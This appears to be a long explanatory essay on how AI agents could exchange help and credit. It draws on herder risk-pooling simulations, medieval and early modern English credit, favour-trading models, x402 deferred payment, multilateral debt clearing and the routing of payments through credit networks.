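Aktipis, Cronk and de Aguiar (2011), in *Risk-Pooling and Herd Survival*, built a computer model of osotua between two households. Each starts with 70 animals and needs at least 64 to support itself. Every year, each herd grows by 3.4 per cent on average and has a one-in-ten chance of a drought or disease that kills about 30 per cent of it. A household with fewer than 64 animals asks its partner for the difference, and the partner gives as many of these as it can without falling below 64. Any household that stays below 64 for two years in a row drops out.

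If a herd of 70 loses 30 per cent, 49 animals remain and the household asks for 15 to get back to 64. A partner with 80 can give all 15 and still have 65, but one with 70 can give only six without falling below 64. Without help, the household's herd would need about eight years of average growth to reach 64, so the household would almost certainly drop out.

Households that followed the osotua rules survived longer than those that never shared. In other runs, households asked at random times, or gave a fixed proportion whenever their partner asked, at rates matching the averages from the osotua runs. These households did no better than those that never shared, and sometimes did worse. Osotua sharing helped because the animals went to whichever household was short of them at the time.

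The second model, in *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016), compared osotua with esile, in which households keep accounts. Esile households also ask for animals when they have fewer than 64, but a partner lends only up to a credit limit, and only if the borrower has no unpaid debt. Borrowers repay when they can do so without falling below 64. If a debt is more than five years overdue, the lender stops dealing with that borrower.

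Cronk and colleagues later published the percentage of households that survived for 50 years under each combination of rules:

| | Partner gives by need | Partner keeps accounts |
|---|---|---|
| **Household gives by need** | 30 | 23 |
| **Household keeps accounts** | 29.5 | 25 |

Pairs of households that gave by need did best, at 30 per cent, followed by pairs that kept accounts, at 25 per cent, and then pairs that never shared. Inequality was also lowest when households gave by need. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and 1 when one person has it all, was 0.42 with need-based giving, 0.52 with accounts and 0.58 without sharing.

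Aktipis and colleagues call need-based giving dominant, but in the usual sense of game theory it isn't. A household whose partner keeps accounts does better to keep accounts as well, with a 25 per cent chance of survival instead of 23. If p is the probability that the partner gives by need, then giving by need is the better choice when

30p + 23(1 − p) > 29.5p + 25(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 0.8. A household should therefore be fairly sure of its partner before it stops keeping accounts. Even this depends on the gap between 30 and 29.5, which is small enough to be chance in a simulation of 10,000 runs. The five-point gap between the two matched pairs is much more reliable.

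The advantage also depends on households giving when they are supposed to. Neither rule consistently beat having no exchange unless they did so at least 80 per cent of the time.

The reason keeping accounts does worse is less clear. Campennì, Cronk and Aktipis (2021), in *Need-Based Transfers Enhance Resilience to Shocks*, argue that lenders cut off defaulters who could have helped them later. But the results barely changed when they varied the permitted delay in repayment from one year to 50, even though a 50-year limit would cut off almost nobody. Lenders' refusal to make a second loan until the borrower repays the first may matter more, since a household can easily have two bad years close together.

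### Losses that strike everyone

A partner can help only if it hasn't been struck too. Suppose each household has a 10 per cent chance of a loss in any year. If losses are independent, then when one household is hit, the other escapes 90 per cent of the time. If a fraction s of losses instead strikes everyone at once, the chance that the partner has escaped falls to 0.9 × (1 − s), which is 36 per cent when s is 0.6.

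Adding partners doesn't solve this problem. If n households split their losses equally, and each household's loss has variance σ² and a correlation ρ with every other household's, the variance of each share is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

A group of 16 reduces the variance to a sixteenth of the original when losses are independent (ρ = 0), but no group can reduce it below 60 per cent of the original when ρ is 0.6.

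Campennì and colleagues tested this in simulated networks of 30 to 100 households over 100 years. When few losses struck all households at once, those that gave according to need survived more often than those that kept accounts, though the difference was often small. In about half of the small-world networks, which have some links that reach across the whole network, need-based giving had an advantage of at least 5 per cent. That advantage disappeared in every type of network once more than about 60 per cent of losses struck everyone. With still more shared losses, households did equally badly under both rules.

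Herders seem to understand the problem, since those in the dry lowlands look for osotua partners in the wetter highlands, where drought is less of a danger but livestock disease is more common. Even so, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, drought and epidemics struck the Maasai everywhere at once. They call this period *Emutai*, roughly "the wiping out", and it ended in social breakdown and civil war.

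AI agents could easily have the same weakness. Two agents that run on the same model, or rent computers from the same company, tend to fail in the same outage. For insurance, an agent should look for partners with a different supplier.

### Where gift exchange fails

Gifts can be a means of domination. Mauss observed that an unrepaid gift lowers the person who accepted it, so a gift too large to repay can put the receiver permanently below the giver. In the potlatch, a contest of giving on the north-west coast of America, chiefs gave away or destroyed large amounts of wealth to outdo their rivals, and Mauss described it as a struggle among nobles for rank. Rank also affects who holds the valuables in Kula, and on Woodlark Island the ten most influential men control about 90 per cent of them.

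People can avoid an unwanted obligation by refusing a gift, and AI agents have done this too. But some people take refusal as hostility, and refusing also stops an exchange that might have helped both sides. Giving by need avoids part of this problem because no one gives until the person in need asks.

Someone who keeps accounts cheats by failing to repay, while an osotua partner cheats by asking without need or by refusing when he could give. *In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need* (Lightner, Pisor and Hagen, 2023) adds both kinds of osotua cheating to the herd model, with groups of 2 to 16 households. Requests made without need did almost no harm as long as households in need still asked too. Refusals always reduced survival, especially in larger groups.

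In each run, every household in a group was equally greedy or equally stingy, so the simulation measured how a habit affects the whole group. It didn't test whether a single greedy household could live off generous ones, so the results don't show that greed is harmless between a cheat and an honest partner.

Lightner and colleagues also asked 218 Maasai in Tanzania how many of 20 imaginary cows they would give to an osotua partner. The average was 2.8 if he had suffered a drought and 2.4 if he wanted to pay for a second wife. Only one person refused to give anything. It is easier to be generous with imaginary cows, but the answers suggest that people don't require strict proof of need. People who named more close partners also had less trouble getting enough food. This fits the idea that osotua works as insurance, though people who are better off may attract more partners.

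The number of partners is also limited, as it was among Lhomi traders. Important Kula chiefs may have hundreds of partners, but minor participants often have fewer than a dozen. Each partnership takes gifts, visits and years of acquaintance. An AI agent could remember millions of partners, but it would still have to put work into gifts for each one before it knew which would help.

### What an agent would need

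An agent taking part in Kula would need memory and a lasting identity, as it would under any rule that requires a return. Beyond that, it would only have to recognise two classes of gift, answer one with the other, and pass each on before a deadline. A program can check all three without estimating what anything is worth.

Under the moka rule, an agent would need a unit of account to tell whether its return exceeded the gift. It would also need a spending limit from its principal, because two agents that both tried to give more each time could use up their budgets much faster than big men use up their pigs.

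To practice hxaro, the agent would have to keep sending small gifts in good times to partners who are unlikely to be in trouble when it is. It would therefore need to know something about what its partners depend on, such as their suppliers and their principals' lines of business.

Osotua requires the least memory, because a giver needs to know only what it has and what its partner is asking for. Judging need is harder. Maasai herds are in plain view, though a man could hide his wealth by keeping animals in other people's herds. Aktipis and colleagues checked for this using livestock counts for 183 Mukogodo Maasai herders in Kenya. The number of animals in a man's herd correlated at 0.98 with the number he owned, so few could have been hiding much. An AI agent's funds and computing quota are normally private, and the agent may have several accounts. Its principal could publish signed balances,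 but a partner would still have to trust that the list was complete.

The agent would also need an equivalent of the 64 animals, a level below which it can't go on working. For many agents a shortage is temporary, because their quota renews the next day or the principal adds funds. Herders have a strong reason to save a partner, since a ruined household can't help them later. An agent that can easily find another code checker has much less reason to rescue the one it knows.

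Finally, both the agent and its principal would have to tolerate unequal balances. A company that audits its agent might see a year of translations with nothing given in return as waste, even if they had secured useful protection.

People can learn this tolerance quickly. Cronk and colleagues had 198 students play a game in pairs. Each player managed a resource that grew and shrank, and players could ask their partners for help. Those who first read a short text about osotua or a similar custom among ranchers gave more than the others and were more willing to give again before getting anything back. They didn't survive longer, but most players in both groups survived to the end, so the game was probably too easy to show a difference.

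A developer could put similar text into an agent's instructions. The survival figures suggest that this would be worthwhile only if the agent had good reason to think its partner was following the same rule.

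## Running accounts and credit limits between two parties

Two agents that don't trust each other enough to give according to need can keep a running account instead. They record what each has done for the other and settle the difference from time to time. Eighteenth-century English merchants kept such records in their ledgers and called them current accounts, according to Gagie (2026).

### How a running account works

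Suppose the publisher's agent and the software firm's agent agree to use the cent as their unit of account. They also agree that neither may owe the other more than 40 cents, and that they will settle on the last day of each month. Their account for March might look like this:

| Date | Entry | Software firm's agent owes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Translation of a contract, 10 cents | 10 |
| 9 March | Translation of a manual, 25 cents | 35 |
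| 14 March | Code check, 20 cents | 15 |
| 21 March | Translation of a web page, 15 cents | 30 |

On 25 March the software firm's agent asks for another translation, worth 20 cents. That would raise its debt to 50 cents, so the publisher's agent refuses until the other agent has checked more code or paid off some of the debt.

On 31 March the two agents compare their records and agree on the balance. They have done a total of 70 cents' worth of work for each other, but the software firm's agent owes only the difference, 30 cents. It can pay in money, do 30 cents' worth of code checking, or ask to carry the debt into April. If it does none of these, the publisher's agent can stop working for it, ask the software firm to pay, or have the publisher sue, though only stopping work is worth the trouble for 30 cents.

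People in late medieval England called this kind of settlement *reckoning*. Johnson (2025), in *Reckoning and Economic Life in Late Medieval England*, describes a 1415 dispute from Writtle, Essex. Margaret atte Tye, a widow, had borrowed a cow from John Herry for the summer, and he had taken one of her cattle for the winter. He had also lent her small sums, carried her malt and sent his wife to reap her land, and she had lent him a spade and a plough-beam. People compared such different things by giving each a value in money, then offset one against another.

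People in late medieval England had good reason not to pay on the spot, because small coins were scarce. By one estimate Johnson cites, the country had about 56 silver pennies per person in 1351 and 13 by 1413. Most of the new coins were gold, which was too valuable for everyday purchases. Reckoning meant people needed coins only for the balances, and they could often pay even those in goods or labour.

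Before the two sides could reckon what they owed each other, they had to agree which dealings belonged in the account and which had been gifts, favours or charity. They could also wait too long to reckon. In 1516 Richard Wyett sued John Bayle at Marlborough for 20 shillings, which he said Bayle had owed since 1503. Bayle replied that he didn't owe that amount because the two still had various sums to reckon, and he asked for the mayor and another man to arbitrate. AI agents could avoid both problems if their principals decided in advance which dealings to count and the agents reckoned every day.

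### Tally sticks

An account is of little use if each side can alter its own copy. One early solution was the split tally, which people in England used from the twelfth century to the early nineteenth. According to University of London's *Tally sticks*, they cut notches of different sizes into a piece of wood to show an amount of money, then split the wood so that each party had a part. If either party tampered with the notches, the two parts no longer matched. Science Museum Group's *Exchequer split tally, English, 1822* records that the Exchequer, which handled the government's money, had separate notches for a penny, a shilling, £1, £20, £100 and £1,000.

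Archaeologists found four unsplit tallies near the carpenter's cabin on the Tudor warship Mary Rose, and Mary Rose's *Tally sticks* suggests that they only helped their owner keep count. Similarly, an AI agent's private log can remind the agent of a debt but can't prove the debt to anyone else. If two agents both sign every entry and each keeps a copy, the log works like a split tally. The signatures prove that both agents accepted the entry, but don't make the debtor settle the debt.

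### Credit in early modern England

The historian Craig Muldrew argues in *The Economy of Obligation* (1998) that people in early modern England did most business on credit rather than with money. Healey (2017), summarising the argument in a review of the book, writes that trade grew faster than the supply of precious metal from about 1530, leaving far too few coins for all the buying and selling. Even the poorest people borrowed and lent. With no credit agencies to consult, people judged one another's creditworthiness by the wealth and conduct of their households.

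This credit also led to many lawsuits. Muldrew (1996), in *The Culture of Reconciliation*, estimated that people began about 60,000 suits a year in the central and regional courts, 400,000 in town courts and more than 500,000 in small rural courts. Together these came to more than one suit a year for every household in the country, and most arose from disputes over credit and contracts. The rural figure is rough, because Muldrew based it mainly on one district of north Yorkshire and checked it against a few other places. Healey wonders whether credit was so new in the sixteenth century, since fewer court records survive from earlier periods.

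Neighbours usually tried to reconcile the two sides before anyone went to court, and creditors could be very patient. Emily Kadens, a law professor, writes in *What Kept Pre-Modern Credit Networks Afloat?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that people often paid years late without losing their good name, though denying a debt was much worse. Some medieval shop accounts suggest that customers eventually repaid more than 90 per cent of what they owed. Some debtors told widows about loans their husbands had never written down.

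Kadens doesn't think concern for reputation explains all this. Creditors also demanded pledges and penalty bonds, asked other people to guarantee debts, and had debtors imprisoned to put pressure on their families and friends. Even so, lending was risky. According to New Histories' *‘Do to others as I would they should do to me’* (2010), the shopkeeper William Stout calculated in 1697 that after nine years in business he had 248 insolvent debtors, who owed him £220 in total. His losses came from many small debts, which averaged just under 18 shillings per debtor.

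Credit reduced the need for coins but didn't remove it. Johnson reports evidence from the royal courts that lending shrank as coins became scarcer in the late Middle Ages, because wealthy merchants rationed credit. He suspects this was true mainly of large, formal loans. Britain's American colonies were also short of coins in the eighteenth century, since Britain forbade them to mint any and sent none of its own. *Observations on money, barter and bookkeeping* finds that colonial traders partly got around the shortage with ingenious ledger entries, but that the lack of money still severely hindered trade.

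### Barter-credit and debt peonage

Anthropologists in the 1950s described similar accounts in poorer regions that produced goods for distant markets, and called the system *barter-credit*. Traders kept their books in money, but hardly any cash changed hands. In the Amazon, for example, people who collected rubber or Brazil nuts came to a trading post once or twice a month. The trader gave them goods on credit, and they owed him future deliveries of rubber or nuts. He had little security for these loans. A producer usually bought from and sold to only one trader, and neither could easily transfer the debt to anyone else.

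A trader who is the only buyer and seller, and also keeps the books, can raise the price of a knife or lower the price of rubber, and his customers may then never get out of debt however much they deliver. *The Peruvian Amazon Co* (2020) describes an extreme case, a British-registered company that extracted wild rubber in the Putumayo region. The company invested little in technology or infrastructure, and relied instead on advancing merchandise on credit and on debt peonage, in which people must work off what they owe their creditor.

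Nobody has shown that AI agents can suffer as the rubber workers did, but their principals could lose money in the same way. If an agent rents its computing from one company, sells all its work to that company, and relies on that company's ledger, the company could change the prices on both sides of the account. The agent's principal could guard against this by fixing the prices for a set period and making sure the agent has another supplier.

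### How much to lend

If the only remedy for default is to stop dealing with the debtor, a self-interested debtor repays only if it values the future relationship at least as much as what it must give up to repay. A creditor can use this condition to work out a credit limit.

Suppose the relationship gives the debtor a surplus of 1 in every round, after its own costs. If δ is again the continuation factor, the future is worth

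δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1 − δ)

With δ = 0.9, the creditor can safely let the debtor owe up to 0.9/0.1 = 9. With δ = 0.5, the limit is 0.5/0.5 = 1. If δ is simply the chance that the relationship lasts another round, the formula gives the expected number of further rounds. A relationship expected to last nine more rounds can therefore support a debt equal to nine rounds of surplus.

The surplus includes only what the debtor couldn't get elsewhere, so a large open market, by making partners easier to find, also makes it safer to cheat them. If the software firm's agent could buy translations from someone else on almost the same terms, it might lose only 0.2 per round without the publisher's agent. With δ = 0.9, the limit would then be 1.8 instead of 9.

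The limit applies to what repayment costs the debtor, which may be much less than the debt is worth to the creditor. Suppose the relationship is worth 9 cents to the software firm's agent, and a code check costs it 2 cents but is worth 10 cents to the publisher's agent. The software firm's agent would pay back at most 9 cents in money, but it would do four code checks, which cost it 8 cents and are worth 40 cents to the publisher's agent. A creditor that can use the debtor's work can therefore lend more than one that accepts only money, if the debtor has time to do the work.

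Prendergast and Stole (2000), in *Barter Relationships*, used similar reasoning to study firms in Russia that traded without cash in the 1990s. In their model, two traders ask each other for goods at random times. An amount q is worth q to the receiver and costs the supplier q²/2, so the best amount to supply is 1. If requests from each trader arrive at rate λ and the traders discount the future at rate r, the supplier will deliver when

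(λ/r) × (q − q²/2) ≥ q²/2

When λ/r is 1 or more, the traders can exchange the full amount, and Prendergast and Stole conclude that "trust can substitute for cash". At 0.5 they can exchange only two-thirds of that amount, and at 0.2 only a third. Traders can raise this share by dealing more often with fewer partners. They may therefore stay with a familiar partner even if someone else could supply the same goods more cheaply, which makes it hard for newcomers to find anyone to trade with.

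### Agents that will soon be shut down

A principal may replace its agent whenever a better model comes out. If the chance of replacement is one in ten each round, δ is at most 0.9 and the credit limit is at most nine rounds of surplus. If the chance is one in two, the limit is at most one round of surplus.

If both sides know a fixed shutdown date, the creditor should never lend. In the last round, the debtor has no future dealings to lose by defaulting, so the creditor should not lend then. The debtor therefore also has nothing to lose by defaulting in the round before, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. If only the debtor knows the date, the creditor will lend too much.

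These results assume that the debt ends when the agent shuts down. If the principal owes the debt and the next agent takes over the account, a shutdown changes nothing for the creditor. The creditor then has to judge whether the principal will stay in business and still want to deal with it. A short-lived agent should therefore open accounts in its principal's name, and a creditor should check that the principal has agreed to this.

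### Counting favours and forgiving debts

A credit limit prevents some useful work, such as the translation that the publisher's agent refused on 25 March. A higher limit would have allowed it but put more at risk. Economists who study the trading of favours have looked for better rules.

In a model Markus Möbius introduced in 2001, two players get chances at random times to do each other a favour, and only the player who has the chance knows about it. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell point out that someone who has done a favour may not be able to tell when the receiver can return it. A partner who does nothing may be selfish or may have had no chance to help. AI agents would often face the same problem, because one agent can't see how busy another is.

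The players can still count the favours they actually do. In the simplest system, each player starts with the same number of chips and hands one over for every favour it receives. A player with no chips gets no more favours until it does a favour itself.

Suppose each player starts with two chips and both get chances to help equally often. The four chips can be divided in five ways, and in the long run each division is equally common. A player's chance to help is wasted when its partner has no chips, which is true in one of the five divisions, so the pair miss 20 per cent of the favours they could have done. If each starts with four chips, there are nine possible divisions and they miss only 11 per cent, but one player can then fall four favours behind.

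Forgiving some debt works nearly as well as allowing larger debts. Suppose the players still start with two chips each, but a player who has all four sometimes returns one for nothing, on average as often as its partner gets a chance to earn one. The pair then spend less time at the limit and miss only 12.5 per cent of favours.

This calculation assumes that both players do every favour they can. In practice, a player who expects forgiveness has less reason to earn its chips back. A player with many chips may also lose interest in earning more, because it won't be able to spend them for a long time. A good rule has to keep both players willing to help.

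*Trading Favors* (Hauser and Hopenhayn, 2008) solves for the best rules for exchanging favours between two players. These rules let the exchange rate between favours depend on how much each player is already entitled to, and let entitlements grow or shrink over time. Players get considerably higher payoffs this way than from a fixed rate of one favour for one. The relative price of favours falls as a player's entitlement rises. The player who is behind also becomes better off during periods when nobody does any favours, so its partner is gradually forgiving the debt.

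Creditors in early modern England also forgave debts on a large scale. Healey reports Muldrew's calculation that this forgiveness redistributed far more money than formal poor relief or traditional charity. However, the creditors weren't necessarily following a rule like Hauser and Hopenhayn's, since Kadens notes that people also wrote off many loans as unpayable.

An AI agent could apply the idea by slightly reducing its partner's debt each month the two don't trade. Its principal would have to approve this in advance, because otherwise the agent would appear to be giving away the principal's money.

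### Deferred payment under x402

Cloudflare, which provides network services to websites, has proposed a simple credit arrangement for x402, the protocol that agents use for small payments. Allen, Whiteside and colleagues, in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, want to delay settlement to leave time for disputes and to let a buyer make one payment instead of many. Cloudflare already did something similar in a trial where web crawlers paid for each page. The crawlers could read many pages, and Cloudflare charged a card or bank account once at the end of the day.

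In the proposed scheme, an agent asks for a page and the server offers deferred payment, with a reference number and a link to the terms. The agent repeats its request with a signed commitment to pay. The server checks the signature against a public key listed in an online directory, sends the page at once and adds the charge to the agent's account. Nothing goes onto a blockchain at this stage. The server later collects all the charges in a single payment by card, bank transfer or stablecoin.

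An agent that reads a thousand pages at a tenth of a cent each would save about $2.50 in network fees by making a single payment of $1 instead of paying for each page separately.

In return, the seller takes on the risk of default. The signature proves which key made the commitment, but not that the key's owner can pay. Allen and colleagues' outline includes neither a credit limit nor a remedy for default, though a seller could put both in its terms. A cautious seller could allow a new customer a few cents of credit and raise the limit after each payment.

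Cloudflare hoped to include the scheme in the next major version of x402. Cloudflare's documentation page *x402* doesn't list it, but does list two others. Under "exact", the buyer pays a fixed amount. Under "upto", the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for what the buyer used.

Deferred payment would help an agent that has money but wants to avoid fees. It would help the code checker that has no money much less, because the bill still has to be paid in ordinary money. The proposed account also runs in only one direction, with the agent buying and the server charging. If the agent wanted to settle its bill by checking the seller's code, the two would have to agree on a price for that work and keep a separate account.

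## Cancelling debts and paying through intermediaries

Two agents with a running account can offset their debts only if each does work for the other. If the publisher's agent keeps translating for an agent that does no work it needs in return, the debt grows until it reaches the credit limit, and the translating stops. But if the debtor is doing work for a third agent, and the publisher's agent owes that third agent, all three can cancel part of what they owe.

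### Cancelling debts around a loop

Suppose agent A owes B 10 cents, B owes C 8 and C owes A 7. No two of them owe each other, so no pair can offset anything. But the three debts form a loop, so the agents can reduce each debt by 7 cents, the size of the smallest. Each agent gives up a claim of 7 cents and gets rid of a debt of 7 cents, so nobody is richer or poorer, and total debts fall from 25 cents to 4.

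| Debt | At first | After cancelling 7 around the loop | After reducing to net positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A owes B | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| B owes C | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| C owes A | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| A owes C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **25** | **4** | **3** |

The last column shows what happens if the agents pay only their net positions. A owes 10 and is owed 7, so it must pay 3, of which B receives 2 and C receives 1. Total debts fall to 3, but C now has a claim on A, though it may never have agreed to give A credit. If A fails to pay, B loses 2 and C loses 1. With only the loop cancelled, B would lose all 3 and C would still have its claim on B. The cash needed is 3 cents either way, because B can pay C with one of the cents it gets from A.

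Financial markets usually net through a central clearing house, which takes over both sides of every debt. Fleischman and Buchman (2026), in *Deepening the Secondary Market*, compare this with cancelling loops of debt. When nobody has any cash, the clearing house cancels much more debt, but it bears the risk of every default, which loop cancellation leaves with the original partners. The gap in the amount cancelled closes as the participants put in cash.

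The general procedure is to find a loop of debts, subtract the smallest debt from every debt in the loop, and repeat until no loops are left. Each round eliminates at least one debt, so the procedure always ends. The order in which loops are removed affects how much debt is cancelled. Suppose A and B owe each other 10, B also owes C 10, C owes D 10, and D owes A 10. If A and B cancel their mutual debts first, they remove 20 and leave a chain of 30 with no loop. If the agents start with the loop through all four, they remove 40 and leave only 10. Fleischman, Dini and Littera (2020) warn in *Liquidity-Saving through Obligation-Clearing and Mutual Credit* against removing loops in the order they turn up, and use software that looks for the largest possible cancellation. The software took about seven seconds to process a month's data, which contained 11,522 debts on average.

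As with a cycle of wants, somebody has to see the whole loop of debts. In the first example, if none of the agents has any cash, A waits for C to pay, C waits for B, and B waits for A. All three must also cancel at the same moment, because if one agent gives up its claim first, its own creditor might not do the same. Computers can handle this by treating the cancellation as a single transaction that either completes or doesn't happen at all.

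The debts must also be in the same unit of account, though that unit need not circulate as a currency. *Cycles Protocol* (Buchman, Dini and colleagues, 2024) bases its design on separating the unit of account from the means of payment. Debts are recorded in one unit and can be discharged with any acceptable asset, or with none.

### Clearing among firms

According to DTCC's *Clearing the Books*, merchants at European fairs first paired off to cancel the debts they owed each other, then met in larger groups to settle the rest through loops and chains. In a chain, if A owed B 10 and B owed C 10, A could pay C directly, leaving B with nothing to pay or collect.

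Slovenia has a national system for clearing debts between firms. Each month, firms tell a government agency called AJPES what they owe. Software finds loops of debt, and AJPES sends each firm a notice of how much to deduct from its debts and from its claims. Fleischman, Dini and Littera report that in 1992, the system's first full year, it cancelled debts worth 7.58 per cent of the country's GDP. At the time, Slovenia had high inflation and had just left Yugoslavia and lost much of its market. In 2012, after the financial crisis, about 14,000 firms cancelled €683 million, or 1.89 per cent of GDP. By 2019, only 2,700 firms took part, and they cancelled €209 million.

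It has since fallen further. The monthly figures in AJPES's *Poročilo o večstranskem pobotu* (2025) add up to about €57.9 million of cancelled debt for the year. In an average month, around 1,000 firms reported debts of about €200 million, and the system cancelled €4.8 million, or 2.4 per cent. More than half of these firms still got rid of some debt each month. The low percentage probably reflects low participation, because a debt can be cancelled only if every other debt in its loop is in the system.

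Fleischman, Dini and Littera simulated debt clearing with full participation, using a year of invoices from Sardex, a trading network in Sardinia. The invoices covered 3,199 firms and about €31 million of sales. If the firms had held back all their payments until the end of each month, loop cancellation alone would have cleared about a quarter of the total. Sardex is a favourable case because its members can spend Sardex credits only with one another, so their debts form more loops than ordinary trade would. The paper's authors include employees of Sardex and of the developer of Slovenia's clearing software.

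A newer system, Cycles Prime, serves firms that trade cryptocurrencies. It cancels debts across several firms without requiring collateral or changing who owes whom. Cycles, a company led by Buchman, announced in May 2026 that it was launching the system with Lynq and FalconX as its main partners.

### Mutual credit

Sardex goes further than clearing by letting members buy from one another before they have earned anything. Each firm starts with a balance of zero. If it buys something for 100 credits, its balance falls to −100 and the seller's rises to +100. The purchase creates the credits, and all balances still add up to zero. When a member with a positive balance later buys from one with a negative balance, the credits disappear. This arrangement is called mutual credit.

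The seller has a claim on the whole membership rather than on the buyer, so it can spend its 100 credits with anyone in the network. The company that runs Sardex limits each firm's debt to about 2 per cent of its annual turnover. Firms also agree to accept credits for sales worth about 10 per cent of turnover. A firm that sells that much for credits and spends none could therefore repay the maximum debt in about ten weeks. Balances bear no interest, and nobody can exchange them for euros.

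Combining this kind of credit with loop cancellation roughly doubled the effect in the simulation. With credit lines of 2 per cent of turnover, the firms could settle about half of their invoices without euros.

The Swiss WIR, founded in 1934, is much older. It began as a circle of small businesses and is now a bank whose credits circulate alongside Swiss francs but aren't backed by them. Stodder (2009), in *Complementary credit networks and macroeconomic stability*, found that businesses use WIR more when the economy is weak and they are short of cash. Stodder and Lietaer (2016), in *The Macro-Stability of Swiss WIR-Bank Credits*, found the same pattern. In a recession, larger firms build up bigger balances and smaller ones spend theirs faster. Slovenian firms also used clearing most in bad times, so firms evidently prefer francs or euros when these are plentiful.

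Because every member accepts Sardex credits, they are a common currency within the network. Unlike dollars, they can be created by a newcomer buying something. The code checker with an empty wallet could therefore buy a translation first and earn the credits back by checking any member's code. But somebody would have to set its credit line, and a new agent has no turnover to base one on. If the agent left without working off its debt, the remaining members would together hold more credits than they owed.

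### Paying through an intermediary

A credit network is a set of parties linked by limits on how much each will let another owe. It has no manager or shared pool of debt. Two parties that don't trust each other can still trade if a chain of others connects them.

Suppose a law firm's agent wants a translation worth 10 cents from the publisher's agent, and the two have never dealt with each other. Both have accounts with the software firm's agent. The publisher's agent lets the software firm's agent owe it up to 40 cents, and the software firm's agent lets the law firm's agent owe it up to 15. All balances are at zero. The payment then takes two steps:

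1. The law firm's agent gives the software firm's agent an IOU for 10 cents.
2. The software firm's agent gives the publisher's agent its own IOU for 10 cents.

The publisher's agent delivers the translation to the law firm's agent. The software firm's agent now owes 10 cents and is owed 10 cents, so it has neither gained nor lost. Each IOU is between two agents that had already agreed to deal on credit. The unused credit has fallen from 15 cents to 5 on one link and from 40 to 30 on the other. If the publisher's agent later buys 10 cents' worth of legal work from the law firm's agent, the payment runs back along the same path and cancels both debts.

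Before that happens, the law firm's agent can't buy another 10-cent translation by the same route, because only 5 cents of credit are left on its link. It could split the payment if a travel company's agent also connected the two, with 8 cents of unused credit on one link and 12 on the other. That second route could carry 8 cents, so the two routes together could carry 13.

In larger networks, routes often share links, so adding up the credit available on each route would count some of it twice. The maximum-flow condition gives the exact limit. It considers every set of links whose removal would leave no route between payer and payee, and totals the unused credit on each set in the direction the payment needs. The largest possible payment equals the smallest of these totals. Standard algorithms can find both this amount and the routes.

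Dandekar, Goel and colleagues (2010), in *Liquidity in Credit Networks*, proved that the choice of route doesn't affect which later payments can succeed, so agents can use any route that works. A payment changes the total credit available to the payer and the payee, but an intermediary's total stays the same because it loses as much on one link as it gains on the other. The proof assumes that intermediaries charge no fee, but the software firm's agent would have good reason to charge one, since it has taken on the risk that the law firm's agent won't pay.

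People have built several such networks. Ripple was an early one, and Trustlines and Circles run on blockchains. The Lightning network, which speeds up cryptocurrency payments, routes them in the same way but replaces trust with escrow, which is money the parties lock up in advance. Because of this shared routing, *Liquidity in Credit Networks with Constrained Agents* (2019) treats Lightning as a credit network. Escrow removes most of the risk of default, but agents without money can't provide it.

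### How often payments fail

Dandekar and colleagues asked whether a credit network would keep working or gradually run out of usable credit. In their model, a random pair of parties tries to make a payment of one unit at each step, and payments in either direction are equally likely. The two sides of each link share a total capacity c. In the long run, each possible division of a single link's capacity is equally common, as with the chips in the game of favours. A link with c = 4 has five possible divisions, so it blocks one payment in five.

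If only one route connects two parties and it has l links, the chance that a payment gets through is

[c/(c + 1)]^l

With c = 4, a payment has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding across one link but only about an 11 per cent chance across ten. In a long line of agents, most pairs are many links apart, so most payments fail. A ring is hardly better, and the success rate in both networks falls towards zero as they grow.

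A central currency can fail too, because buyers run out of money. If n traders share C units of money, a payment fails with probability

(n − 1)/(C + n − 1)

This gives a standard for judging a credit network with the same total credit. When every party has a link to every other, the credit network's failure rate is within a constant factor of the currency's, and both rates fall towards zero as the network grows. The failure rate of a star, in which everyone has one link to a central hub, is also within a constant factor of the currency's, but only larger credit limits reduce it.

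Most real networks lie between a line and a complete set of links, so Dandekar and colleagues simulated two kinds of random network. One linked parties purely by chance. In the other, newcomers were more likely to link to parties that already had many links. Each link had a capacity of one unit. With an average of ten links per party, 22 to 25 per cent of payments failed, compared with about 17 per cent under the formula for a central currency with the same total credit. In networks of 200 parties with 25 links each, fewer than 10 per cent failed, compared with 7 per cent under the formula. Varying the number of parties between 20 and 500 made no difference as long as the average number of links stayed the same.

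Agents therefore lose little by doing without a common currency if each has a couple of dozen credit partners, or fewer partners with larger limits. But in the model, every agent buys from others as often as they buy from it. An agent that only buys will use up the credit on its links, and nothing will replenish it. An agent whose work nobody wants can't pay for long under any system, but in a credit network its used-up links also block payments that other agents try to route through it. The limits in the model are also fixed in advance. In practice, agents would cut them when they became worried about a partner, probably at the same time as other agents did.

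Connecting every agent to a single hub requires the fewest links, which makes relying on one attractive. Hubs may also form without anyone planning them. Tomašev and colleagues note that local hubs of activity have emerged in digital community currencies. If a hub goes offline, every payment that depends on it stops, and a hub with no rivals can set high fees. Agents could limit both problems by keeping accounts with at least two large intermediaries that don't share a computing supplier.

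### What a defaulter can take

If the law firm's agent buys as much as it can and then disappears, it can take no more than 15 cents, because every purchase has to go through its link to the software firm's agent. Creating a thousand false identities that give one another unlimited credit wouldn't help, since they would all have to pay through the same link. Dandekar and colleagues state the general rule that honest parties together can lose no more than the credit they have extended to dishonest ones.

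The loss also falls first on the agent that misjudged the defaulter. The software firm's agent still owes the publisher's agent for the translations, even though it will never collect from the law firm's agent. Each agent therefore has a strong reason to set its limits carefully, and it can do so from its own dealings without knowing anything about the rest of the network.

This protection weakens if the intermediary can't afford the loss. Suppose the software firm's agent owes the publisher's agent 15 cents and has only 5 cents apart from its worthless claim. It pays the 5 and defaults on the other 10. The combined loss is still 15 cents, but the publisher's agent now bears 10 of it because of a default by an agent to which it never gave credit. The publisher's agent may then be unable to pay its own creditors, and agents further along the chain may cut their credit limits as a precaution.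 Dandekar and colleagues left open how quickly a network would lose its ability to make payments in such a cascade.

An agent can reduce this risk by keeping the total credit it gives below what it could afford to lose. Its principal could also guarantee its debts. However, the limit on losses applies only to credit already given. If the software firm's agent writes off the 15 cents and opens a new account for what is really the same party, it can lose 15 more.

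### When an IOU becomes money

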